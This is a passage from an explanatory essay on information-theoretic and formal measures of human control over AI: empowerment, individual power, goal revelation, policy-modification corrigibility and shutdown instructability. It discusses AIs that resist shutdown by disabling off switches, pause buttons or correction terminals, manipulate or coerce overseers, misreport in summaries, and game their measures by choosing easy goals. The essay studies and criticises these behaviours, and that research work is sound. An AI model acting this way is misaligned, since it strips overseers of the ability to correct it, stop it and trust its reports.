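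But the passenger's 4 bits are enough only if the driver goes where they are told. In another of Ashby's examples, a buyer protects equipment from voltage fluctuations by picking one of three stabilisers from a catalogue. The choice takes less than 2 bits, and he acknowledges how heavily the buyer depends on the manufacturer. A principal who chooses one of three AI models to monitor their agents depends in the same way on that model's developer. They also depend on the monitor not sharing the agents' faults, which is a concern if both are built on the same model.

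Summaries save capacity by omitting information, which readers cannot recover from the summary alone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves an agent's high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in the details of a command. If the agent writes the summary, the omissions may not be random. An agent that reports "all checks passed" whatever happened conveys no information, however long and detailed the report is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore argues that putting a human in the loop is useful only if they can "independently see into the loop". One remedy is to compare a random sample of summaries with the underlying records to estimate how much the summaries omit, which takes much less effort than reading everything.

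Even a person with accurate information needs time and the means to act on it. Chin and colleagues count reaction time, reach and available force as part of requisite variety. These limits are easier to check by testing people than by calculating entropies. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether overseers detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether the system recovers.

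Every link a person can see may also have ample capacity without giving them any control. For example, a user's requests can specify the goal exactly but never affect the outcome if the assistant ignores them.

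## Does more influence mean that people get what they want?

More influence does not necessarily mean that people get what they want. Empowerment, transfer entropy and controllability are all as high for the scrambling assistant as for the obeying one, although the scrambling assistant never delivers what the person asked for. A newer approach measures how likely a person would be to attain each goal they might have. It gives the scrambling assistant the lowest possible score, but it requires a list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue them.

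### The chance of attaining a goal

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed a measure that roughly counts the goals a person can attain. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derived most of this measure's form from axioms and called it individual power. A goal is a set of states of the world, as in Chin and colleagues' definition of control. For example, "being in Paris" is the set of all states in which the person is in Paris.

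For each goal g on a list, we first work out the person's capability, which is how likely they would be to attain g if they pursued it. The capability is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if events have come to an end without it. In every other state s,

C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′.

The factor γ is slightly below 1, so a goal counts a little less the longer it takes to attain. With the assistant that delivers the wrong outcome 10% of the time, a person who can ask again once succeeds at the first attempt with probability 0.9 and at the second with probability 0.09. If γ is 0.95, their capability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.95² ≈ 0.94, compared with 0.99 without discounting.

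The average depends on how the world, the AI and the person behave. The AI's policy stays the same for every goal, because the AI doesn't know which goal the person has. The person's policy changes with the goal, and a model has to predict what the person would do for each one.

Heitzig and Potham give six axioms for capability. For example, capability must depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events, and it must be zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal. Many formulas satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham describe their choice of the simplest one as pragmatic.

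### From capabilities to individual power

Individual power combines the capabilities into one number:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all the goals g on the list.

If a person can attain any of k goals with certainty and has no chance of attaining the others, their individual power is log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much a goal counts when attaining it is uncertain.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms. Power must depend only on the capabilities, not on which goals they belong to, and must rise whenever any capability rises. If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it must not affect which situation gives the person more power. Adding an unattainable goal to the list must change nothing. Under these requirements, the score must be based on a sum with one term for each goal.

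Three further axioms determine the rest. The first is that discounting all the capabilities by the same factor must not change which of two situations gives the person more power, so each term has to be the capability raised to some exponent. The second is that moving some probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, so the exponent has to be greater than 1. The third is that if a situation consists of two independent parts, and each goal combines a goal for one part with a goal for the other, the person's power must be the sum of their power in the two parts, which requires a logarithm.

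Individual power can be higher for more reliable outcomes even when empowerment is the same. For example, empowerment is 1 bit both for a choice between two certain outcomes and for a choice between two coin tosses that have four different outcomes in all. Individual power with an exponent of 2 is 1 bit for the certain outcomes but zero for the coin tosses, because 4 × (½)² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. With an exponent of 1, individual power is 1 bit in both cases.

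Heitzig and Potham suggest an exponent of 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. With four goals, someone who can attain any of them has 2 bits of power, and someone who gets a random outcome whatever they do has −2 bits. The table compares the two exponents with empowerment, ignoring discounting.

| What the assistant delivers | Individual power, exponent 1 (bits) | Individual power, exponent 2 (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
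|---|---|---|---|
| The requested outcome | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The requested outcome 90% of the time, otherwise a random wrong one | 1.85 | 1.70 | 1.37 |
| Outcome 1 every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A random outcome every time | 0 | −2 | 0 |

### When individual power exceeds empowerment

For the assistant that is right 90% of the time, individual power is higher than empowerment with either exponent. With an exponent of 1, this is an instance of a general result by Heitzig and Potham, who proved that individual power is at least as high as empowerment when there is a single round, each outcome is a separate goal, and the person always takes the action with the best chance of success.

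The proof can reuse the scores from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which measure how far each action's outcome probabilities depart from an overall pattern. Whatever pattern we choose, the capacity can't exceed the highest score. So we choose a pattern in which each outcome's probability is proportional to the best chance anyone has of getting it. Here the four best chances are 0.9 each and add up to 3.6, so each outcome gets a probability of 0.9/3.6 = ¼. No action can make an outcome more than 3.6 times as likely as in the pattern, so no score can exceed log₂ 3.6 ≈ 1.85 bits, which is the individual power. The capacity therefore can't exceed the individual power either.

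Flagging each failure would raise the capacity but not individual power, because the person would succeed just as often. This is partly why the two measures differ.

The result no longer holds if people make mistakes. Suppose someone using the obeying assistant asks for the right outcome only half the time and otherwise picks one of the other three. Their empowerment is still 2 bits, but their individual power with an exponent of 1 is log₂ (4 × ½) = 1 bit. The result can also fail for exponents above 1, as the coin tosses show. Heitzig and Potham proved a weaker version for these exponents, which subtracts a penalty from empowerment for uncertainty about each action's outcome.

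### A chain of inequalities

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. It is the mutual information between a person's goal G and the course of events ξ (xi) that follows, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. Their main theorem is

B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s).

From left to right, the terms are a lower bound calculated from individual power, goal revelation, the directed information from the person's actions to events, and empowerment. The theorem uses the version of empowerment with feedback and counts the whole course of events as the outcome. For the lower bound, it also assumes that the N goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies two of them. Unlike Heitzig and Potham, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow the exponent to be exactly 1 and discounting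 to be left out, and they do both in their examples.

The floor comes from a guessing game. An observer watches what happens and guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, and the person's average success rate is at least 2^I/N. Fano's inequality then limits how uncertain the observer can still be. Cao used the same inequality to turn a limit on information into a minimum error rate, whereas here a limit on the error rate gives a minimum amount of information:

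B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^I/N.

Here h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If e is no better than the error rate of random guessing, the floor is zero.

Goal revelation can't exceed directed information because the person's goal affects events only through their actions. The usual proof that information can't increase along a chain doesn't work if the person reacts to events. For example, if events are pure chance and the person's only action is to report whether the first one matched their goal, the events alone reveal nothing about the goal. But someone who also sees the report can learn something about it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use a result by Massey that holds for channels with feedback.

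The difference between the two quantities is influence unrelated to the goal. A toddler who hits the obeying assistant's buttons at random generates 2 bits of directed information but reveals no goal. If people always act the same way for a given goal, the difference is zero.

Directed information can't exceed empowerment for the same reason that effective empowerment can't: empowerment is a maximum over all possible behaviour.

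All four quantities are equal for the assistant that is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong outcome at random. Individual power is 1.85 bits, which gives an error rate of 0.1 and a floor of 1.37 bits, the same as empowerment. Individual power can therefore exceed empowerment, but the floor derived from it can't. If the assistant's errors were predictable, the floor would be lower than the other quantities. For example, if the assistant always erred by choosing the next outcome on the list, goal revelation and empowerment would rise to 1.53 bits, while the floor would stay at 1.37.

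The theorem guarantees that people who can attain their goals have influence, but not that people with influence can attain their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct two examples that show why.

### Influence over the wrong things

In the first example, a person can enter one of four rooms or flip one of seven switches on a board. The person has three steps, and each of the four possible goals is to enter a particular room. An AI determines which controls work.

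If the AI blocks the rooms and enables the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or wait at each of the three steps. This gives 8³ = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the person cannot attain any of the goals. If the AI instead enables the rooms and freezes the board, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any step, or never enter one. This gives only 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible courses of events, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits of empowerment, although the person can attain every goal.

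| What the AI enables | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Individual power (bits) | Goals within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 9 | 0 | −∞ | None |
| The rooms | 3.70 | 2 | 2 | All four |

An AI that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the board. It would make the same choice if only the final state counted, because the board has 64 reachable arrangements and gives 6 bits, compared with 2.32 bits for the rooms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the board gives more empowerment whenever there are more switches than goals, and that the difference grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases.

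The example is artificial, but the problem seems likely to arise in real software. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust is. An assistant could offer thousands of combinations of fonts, voices and colour schemes but refuse to cancel a subscription. Someone with four possible goals needs at most 2 bits of influence to choose between them, so any further empowerment would not help them.

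A person could also flip the switches to signal which room they wanted. Goal revelation would then rise to as much as 2 bits, but the rooms would still be closed.

### An interface that swaps the goals

The second example has two goals. A working interface delivers the intended goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. A scrambled interface is identical except that it delivers the other goal.

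Goal revelation is 0.9 bits with either interface, because in nine cases out of ten an observer who knows how the interface works can tell which of the two goals the person had, which is worth 1 bit, and in the tenth they learn nothing. But people attain their goal 90% of the time with the working interface and never with the scrambled one. Scrambling the interface therefore lowers individual power from log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits to minus infinity, and the floor from 0.53 bits to zero.

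This failure is more general than the example. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if relabeling the goals leaves a measure unchanged, that measure can't guarantee any level of success. Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so every measure built from it has this problem, including empowerment and transfer entropy. Using more data or a longer horizon would not solve it.

One could try to detect scrambling indirectly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that Reddy, Levine and Dragan, in earlier work on interfaces that learn from their users, also noticed that shuffling the keys leaves the information from commands to results unchanged. Reddy and colleagues added a second term to their objective, assuming that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface. Individual power doesn't rely on that assumption because it directly measures whether people attain their goals.

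### How often the measures agree

Both examples were designed to make the measures disagree, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 simulated random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions, each leading to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to achieve the one they wanted.

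The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they must. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The goal had an entropy of 2.32 bits, so an observer usually learned little about it. Noise caused most of this loss. Another 0.14 bits were lost on average because the same action was sometimes best for two or more goals, so people with different goals behaved identically.

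Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor were highest in the same state in 41.8%. The second figure also applies to goal revelation and individual power, because the floor and individual power rank these states in the same order.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare these rates to a coin flip, which understates the agreement, because unrelated measures would pick the same one of the 50 states only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also mostly small. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But the simulation favoured agreement, as they acknowledge, because it had no useless switches and no scrambling. Agreement also fell as they added actions and outcomes, and real environments have far more of both.

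### Scores for the five assistants

For the five example assistants, every capability is either 0 or 1, so whatever the exponent, individual power is the logarithm of the number of goals the person attains. The table counts only the delivered outcome as the course of events. If the observer could also see the requests, goal revelation would be 2 bits even for the ignoring assistant.

| Assistant | Goals the person can attain | Individual power (bits) | Floor (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
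|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrambles | None | −∞ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Persuades | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Narrows | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |

Individual power is the only one of these measures that ranks the obeying assistant first and the scrambling assistant last. It gives the persuading assistant a low score because it compares the outcome with the goal people had before the conversation.

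The ignoring assistant scores zero even though it always satisfies people with goal 1. Chin and colleagues exclude goals that are certain to be met anyway. The logarithm has the same effect here, because a single such goal contributes log₂ 1 = 0.

The score of minus infinity is possible because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop Heitzig and Potham's requirement that the list of goals cover every state, including the current one. Under that requirement, at least one goal always holds already, so individual power can't be negative. If we restored it by adding the goal of staying in the starting situation, and counted that goal as attained at the start, the assistants would rank in the same order, with 0 bits for the scrambling assistant, 1 for the ignoring and persuading assistants, 1.58 for the narrowing assistant and 2.32 for the obeying assistant.

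Once people learn the pattern, scrambling stops doing harm and their individual power rises from minus infinity to 2 bits. Empowerment is 2 bits both before and after they learn it, so it doesn't reflect the value of knowing how the assistant works. People could never learn the pattern if the assistant changed it before every request.

### Who chooses the list of goals?

Individual power depends heavily on how finely the list of goals divides up what people might want. One assistant might bring only coffee but let its user choose from eight cups, while another lets its user choose tea or coffee but always uses the same one of those cups. If the goals are "tea" and "coffee", the first assistant gives its user 0 bits and the second gives 1. If the list instead contains "tea" and a separate goal for coffee in each of the eight cups, the first gives 3 bits and the second still gives 1, so whoever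 writes the list can reverse the ranking without changing either assistant.

The axioms make this worse by requiring all goals to count equally. Losing the ability to call an ambulance reduces a person's power by the same amount as losing the ability to choose a blue cup. Heitzig and Potham mention replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely the person is to have each goal. But this would give little weight to rare emergencies and require the AI to form beliefs about what the person wants, which their approach was meant to avoid.

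Overlapping goals are another problem. Suppose an assistant books a trip to Paris whatever its user asks for. If the list of goals contains "be in Paris", "be in France", "be in Europe" and "be somewhere with a metro", the user attains all four and has 2 bits of individual power without any influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this in their main theorem by requiring that goals don't overlap. For goals that do overlap, they give a second lower bound, which compares people's success rate with the rate expected by chance and would be zero in this example.

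Heitzig and Potham recognise that people could misspecify or manipulate the list of goals. They hope to derive it from what language models have learned about human goals in general, without needing data about any particular person. They also suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to choose. But this brings back the problem with the switches, because if each arrangement of the board is a goal, the board gives 6 bits of individual power and the rooms give only 2.32, ignoring discounting. The measure works in that example because someone has chosen to count the rooms as goals and leave out the switches.

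An AI that chose its own list of goals could also pick ones that were easy to meet. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that an AI maximising individual power could game the measure in this way. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" in the choice of goals and in the model of human behaviour.

### Predicting what the person would do

The model of human behaviour can matter as much as the list. A developer who assumes that users of the scrambling assistant have read a manual explaining the pattern will calculate a score of 2 bits, but if nobody has read it, the correct score is minus infinity. The theorem also applies to a real person only as far as the model of that person is accurate.

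Such a model is also hard to test, because it has to predict how people would pursue goals they don't have. For example, data on what a vegetarian orders is little help in predicting how they would try to get a steak. Data from people who eat steak might help, but those people may differ from the vegetarian in other ways.

The model in the 2025 version is deliberately unrealistic. Heitzig and Potham assume that people expect the AI to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out, because this gives the AI an incentive to make commitments. The assumption could badly distort a measurement of power. If the obeying assistant had promised nothing, people in the model would expect every request to fail, so they would have no reason to prefer one over another. If they then chose at random, each would get the right outcome a quarter of the time, and their individual power with an exponent of 1 would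 be zero. That power would rise to 2 bits as soon as the assistant promised to obey, even though the assistant would behave the same way.

Leaving human limitations out of the model would be worse. In one well-known objection to maximising human empowerment, an AI gives someone the "control panel of the universe". The panel can bring about anything, but the person isn't clever enough to operate it, and most of the buttons they are likely to press do something useless or harmful. With a million buttons, each leading to a different outcome, their empowerment is almost 20 bits. If they can only press buttons at random, their individual power is zero with an exponent of 1 and about −20 bits with an exponent of 2.

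Heitzig and Potham analyse a less extreme case, in which people are more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, but make more mistakes as the number of options grows. The table shows the case where people are 21 times as likely to choose the right option as each wrong one.

| Number of options | Chance of choosing the right one | Individual power, exponent 1 (bits) | Individual power, exponent 2 (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
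|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 84% | 2.07 | 1.82 | 2.32 |
| 20 | 53% | 3.39 | 2.46 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 18% | 4.13 | 1.61 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 4.36 | −1.24 | 9.97 |

With an exponent of 2, individual power is highest at 20 options. For an exponent ζ above 1, if the right option is r times as likely as each wrong one, individual power is highest at (r − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With an exponent of 1, individual power levels off as options are added but never falls, so the measure would not penalise an AI for overwhelming its user. This is a good reason to prefer a higher exponent, even though a higher exponent makes the relation to empowerment less simple.

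The answer to the control-panel objection depends on how accurately it models the way people choose, and having more options does not always make them harder to use. A keyboard can produce more texts than anyone could read, but people can usually type the sentence they want. A model that treated every possible text as an item on a menu would wrongly imply that keyboards make people powerless.

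## Can these measures tell whether an AI accepts correction?

Most of the measures so far do not show whether an AI accepts correction, because they measure a person's influence on the world, and an AI that refuses every correction can still be very helpful. A measure of corrigibility has to capture the person's influence on the AI itself. One proposal applies channel capacity to the AI's policy. The score falls to zero when an AI disables its correction mechanism, but it depends very little on whether the available corrections matter.

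### Influence through an AI and influence over it

Suppose a household assistant can carry out 1,024 different requests, but also sends recordings of its owner's conversations to an advertiser. The requests give the owner 10 bits of empowerment. If the owner could also switch off the recording, the number of possible outcomes would double and their empowerment would rise to 11 bits, so refusing this correction lowers it by only one bit. An assistant that could carry out half as many requests but let the owner switch off the recording would also give them 10 bits, so one cannot tell from the score whether the owner can correct the assistant.

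Complete control over a program can also give a person very little influence over anything else, as when someone can rewrite every line of a chess program on an offline computer.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes four requirements for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. None of them depends on how much the AI helps anyone. A corrigible AI must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least report the problem. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates new systems.

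*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes giving AI models the overriding goal of empowering particular people to guide, correct and control them. This is still empowerment, but over the AI instead of the world.

### Policy-modification corrigibility

Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, proposed a way to measure this. A human and an AI each follow a policy, and a fixed rule of the environment determines how their actions change both policies. The AI's corrigibility is then

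C(n) = max I(P; Qₙ | s, q), where the maximum runs over all distributions p(P).

P is the human's policy now, and Qₙ is the AI's policy at a later time n. The current state s and the AI's current policy q are given. P can be any policy "cognitively accessible" to the human, so people who understand more can have a higher score. If nothing is random, C(n) is the logarithm of the number of different policies the human could give the AI by time n.

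In the example of the five assistants, a policy assigns one of four outcomes to each of four requests, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible policies. Suppose each assistant also has an update menu that can install any of these policies. The table compares Turner's measure with the person's empowerment over the next delivery using requests alone.

| Assistant | Update menu | Empowerment (bits) | Policy-modification corrigibility (bits) |
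|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | Works | 2 | 8 |
| Obeys | Locked | 2 | 0 |
| Ignores | Works | 0 | 8 |
| Ignores | Locked | 0 | 0 |

The two measures are independent here. The obeying assistant responds to every request, but requests change only its actions and leave its policy unchanged. Turner makes the same point with an AI that jumps left whenever the human does. That AI would not be particularly corrigible if its rule for copying the human were fixed.

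Turner illustrates the measure with a human and an AI choosing whether to paint a room's walls red or blue. The human can attempt to paint them, insist on a colour, or type a new policy for the AI into a terminal. The AI can do nothing, switch the terminal on or off, or try to get a particular colour by persuasion, manipulation or force. Persuasion overrides an attempt to paint but not an insistence on a colour. Force always works and also overrides any attempt to change the AI's policy. Manipulation has the same effect as force with probability x. On the first turn, only the AI's action has any effect.

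Turner gives no scores for this example, but we can calculate them if we assume the terminal accepts 1,024 policies besides the current one.

| What the AI does | After one attempt at correction (bits) | After three attempts (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only persuades | 10 | 10 |
| Manipulates, with x = 50% | 5 | 8.75 |
| Forces a colour every turn | 0 | 0 |
| Disables the terminal on the first turn | 0 | 0 |

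Persuasion does not lower the score, because the human can still go to the terminal. Manipulation halves the score for a single attempt, because half of all corrections then fail and leave the AI as it was. The example stipulates which of the AI's actions are manipulation, but in practice much of the difficulty is recognising manipulation.

Disabling the terminal lowers the score even if nobody planned to use it. The test of correction requires this, and transfer entropy fails to do it because it cannot detect an unused veto. The score is also zero if the AI kills or incapacitates the human before any change to its policy. According to Turner, almost any reward that depends only on the state of the room would make it optimal for the AI to force one colour, which gives the lowest possible score. An AI could therefore learn to resist correction without being rewarded for resisting.

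### Which corrections count?

Turner and several people who commented on his post found serious problems with the measure. One is that it counts trivial changes as much as important ones. If an AI had 1,000 independent binary settings for situations that never arise, they would give its user 1,000 bits. A shutdown option counts as one more policy, so adding it to 1,024 others raises the score by only 0.0014 bits. An AI could therefore remove its off switch with almost no effect on its score. One commenter pointed out that an AI rewarded for this kind of corrigibility would prefer to allow irrelevant changes, because they would not interfere with it later.

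*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) suggests a stricter standard called "corrective leverage", the degree to which a limited correction produces a change that generalises, instead of a local patch or no meaningful update. For example, if a user tells an agent not to delete their tax records, the agent should become more careful with other important files. This standard would exclude settings for situations that never arise. But an agent that generalised well from corrections about fonts and ignored corrections about deleting files could still have high corrective leverage, unless somebody decided which corrections matter.

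Turner notes that the AI might install the opposite of whatever the human specifies. If every policy the person chose led to a different wrong one, the update menu would still give them 8 bits, because relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed for goals. This failure could be worse than having no way to correct the AI, because someone who tried to make it more cautious would make it more reckless.

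The measure also gives a higher score to a choice among many bad policies than to a choice among fewer good ones. A commenter imagined 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. Being able to install only the bad policies would score about 166 bits, while being able to install only the good ones would score about 100. The same thing happens on a small scale with the scrambling assistant. If its update menu offered only the 81 policies that never deliver what the person requests, the score would be 6.3 bits. A menu with only the current policy and the obeying one would score 1 bit, although only this second menu lets the person fix the problem.

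The commenter proposed weighting changes by how much people care about them, using either human utility or a probability for each change the human might want. We could also apply individual power to the AI, where the goals are the policies that someone might want to install. An AI that always installed the wrong policy would then get the lowest score. But this gives up the main attraction of Turner's measure, which is that nobody has to specify what people want.

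The score also ignores how much harm or effort a correction involves. In Turner's extreme case, an AI that kills the human just before changing its policy in the way they asked would get a high score. A commenter described an AI that obeys anyone who first enters its torture chamber. It would also score highly, because the maximum includes human policies that nobody would choose. One suggested remedy is to count a policy as less accessible the more harm or effort it takes to find and install.

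Finally, the score depends on the chosen time n. If the human can change only one bit of the AI's policy per turn, the score is at most 1 bit after one turn and 8 bits after eight. An AI that ignored all corrections for an hour and then accepted them could get the maximum score when n is one day, even though a human could not stop it within a minute. No value of n is obviously correct, and a commenter noted that putting the measure into an AI's objective would require choosing one or adding up the scores for all of them.

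Turner replied that he was proposing an interesting measurement, not a solution to corrigibility. He wrote that the measure captures only part of the idea, is hard to calculate, and is "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against". This reply addresses the objections about what an AI would do to raise its score better than it addresses the others, because a measurement that barely changes when an AI loses its off switch is misleading even if no AI is trying to exploit it.

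### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt define a variant of corrigibility without using information theory. In their model, the AI acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI responds. The system, including any other agents the AI has created, then either shuts down or continues, and this affects the human's utility. They call an AI shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

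- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the AI ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them on average, given the information they have.
- Caution: if the AI were shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least zero, where zero is a neutral level.

They prove that any AI that meets all three conditions is beneficial, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least zero. When continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient AI complies. The human therefore does at least as well as if the AI always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down would give an expected utility of at least zero.

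The main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose it is worth 1 to half its users and −3 to the other half, while shutting it down is worth 0. If the users it harms notice and ask it to stop, the average value across all users is ½. If they don't notice, the average is −1, even though the chatbot would have stopped if asked.

Capacity only partly measures obedience. The channel from request to shutdown has a capacity of 1 bit if the AI is obedient, but also if it shuts down only when the human asks it to continue. No capacity measure captures vigilance, because capacity depends on the most informative way of choosing requests and so is the same whether or not the AI has kept the human well informed. Capacity doesn't measure caution either, because the number of bits does not depend on whether an outcome is good or bad.

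Caution rules out an AI avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. If an AI ran a city's electricity grid in a way that nobody else could take over, a vigilant person would see that switching it off would cause a blackout, so they would leave it running. The AI would never have disobeyed, and the channel from request to shutdown would still have a capacity of 1 bit.

An AI is non-obstructive, in Turner's term, if the human would do at least as well with it as by shutting it down, even if the human's values and behaviour changed in various ways. Carey and Everitt also prove that an AI passes this test for every change that preserves the human's vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

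An AI can fail the test even if it works out when it should shut down. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what they ask, but still stops whenever stopping is best for the user. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would give them a utility of −1, compared with zero for shutting it down. A measure based only on good outcomes would not detect this loss of control.

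The guarantee of benefit does not extend to weaker forms of corrigibility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves this with two examples. In the first, an AI truthfully asks for permission and waits for an answer, but the overseer always approves, and every approved action has a utility of −2. In the second, an AI disables its off switch at once and then does something slightly beneficial. Therefore, neither accepting correction nor doing good implies the other without further conditions, such as vigilance.

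Carey and Everitt's definition is difficult to apply because vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if developers had that function, they could build an AI to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. The definition is also strict, since obedience and vigilance must both hold with probability 1. Of the three conditions, developers could test only obedience without knowing what is good for the person. They would still have to define shutdown, which is hard for a system that has passed work on to other agents.

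Shutting down on every request may not be desirable for an AI. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires shutdown only in specified circumstances, because different shutdown behaviour may be best in different situations. A self-driving car, for example, should probably leave the motorway before shutting down. The paper also allows an AI to encourage people to shut it down when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. A rule against all influence on shutdown requests would forbid this.

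Other researchers define corrigibility by the AI's incentives. A method called utility indifference compensates the AI with reward if it is shut down, so that it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown. Carey and Everitt point out that such an AI still has no reason to ensure that its instructions are correct, so the method does not guarantee vigilance by itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) applies a related idea to updates. The AI predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent an update without penalty, and this prediction also determines its reward if it accepts the update. Agents learned the resulting goals and behaved as intended in two experiments in gridworlds, which are simple simulated grids.

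### Does valuing human power make an AI corrigible?

An AI that valued human power might accept correction for that reason, so corrigibility might not need to be measured separately. Heitzig and Potham studied an AI whose objective is based on individual power and found that it would have some reasons to be corrigible and some reasons not to be.

In one of their examples, a person wants the AI to do either A or B, and each answer they give is wrong with probability ε. The AI commits in advance to a number k. It will act once the person has given an order and confirmed it k − 1 times, and if any of the answers disagree, the process starts again. The person's capability for each goal is

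C = γᵏp / (1 − γᵏr).

Here p = (1 − ε)ᵏ is the chance that all k answers are right, r is the chance that they disagree, and γ is the discount per step. The results below are for an error rate of ε = 10% and a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

| Answers required, including the order | Chance of eventually getting the right outcome | Average number of steps | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.0 | 0.891 |
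| 2 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 99.98% | 6.1 | 0.941 |

Two answers are best, so the AI asks for confirmation once and then obeys. Asking again would prevent a few more mistakes, but the delay would outweigh that benefit. If the discount factor were 0.9, even one confirmation would lower the person's capability from 0.81 to 0.77, so the AI would act immediately. As the error rate rises, the best number of confirmations can first increase and then decrease, because people also make more mistakes when confirming correct orders.

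Heitzig and Potham note that an AI maximising empowerment would have no reason to ask for confirmation, because empowerment does not account for human mistakes. Asking gives people a chance to correct themselves before the AI acts, which is part of corrigibility. But this calculation assumes that the AI cares only about the person's power at the next stage. An AI that also valued the person's later power would have another reason to delay, since the person keeps the choice between A and B until the AI acts.

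Another example is about whether the AI lets people switch it off. The AI can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button, and each working button adds 1 bit to the human's power. The human has y bits from other sources while the AI is active, but only x bits while it is paused or after it is destroyed. The AI expects that, if the buttons are enabled, the human will pause it a fraction p of the time and destroy it with probability q at each step.

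Heitzig and Potham find that for most combinations of these numbers, the AI enables the pause button and disables the destroy button. A pause costs the human y − x bits only while it lasts, whereas destruction costs them that much for ever. In their approximation for large x and y, the AI prefers a working pause button to no buttons if

pγ(y − x) < 1,

where γ is now the AI's own discount factor. The 1 on the right is the bit that the button adds, and the left side is roughly the power that the human loses through pauses.

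They also simulated an AI that raises the human's power from 90 to 100 bits and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the AI expected the human to pause it less than about one eleventh of the time, it enabled only the pause button, unless the risk of destruction was negligible. If it expected more pauses, it disabled both buttons. By their approximation, it would leave the destroy button working only if it expected the human to press it less than about once in a thousand steps.

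So this AI allows correction as long as people rarely use it. It also becomes less corrigible as it becomes more useful. If its help were worth 20 bits instead of 10, it would tolerate pauses only about 5% of the time. Carey and Everitt's caution condition is meant to prevent this situation, in which people cannot switch an AI off without losing a lot.

Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether refusing to be paused or destroyed is undesirable when the refusal increases human power overall. This defence is reasonable if the AI's estimates are reliable, but x, y, p and q all come from the AI's own model of the world. An AI that greatly overestimated how much it was helping would disable the buttons just when people most needed them.

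## Can these measures detect manipulation of the human?

An AI that accepts every correction can still influence which corrections people ask for. Capacity-based measures don't detect this because they use the best case across everything a person might do, so the persuading assistant still scores the full 2 bits. A measure can detect the persuasion only if it limits what counts as possible for the person or includes the AI's influence on the human.

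### Choices a person could really make

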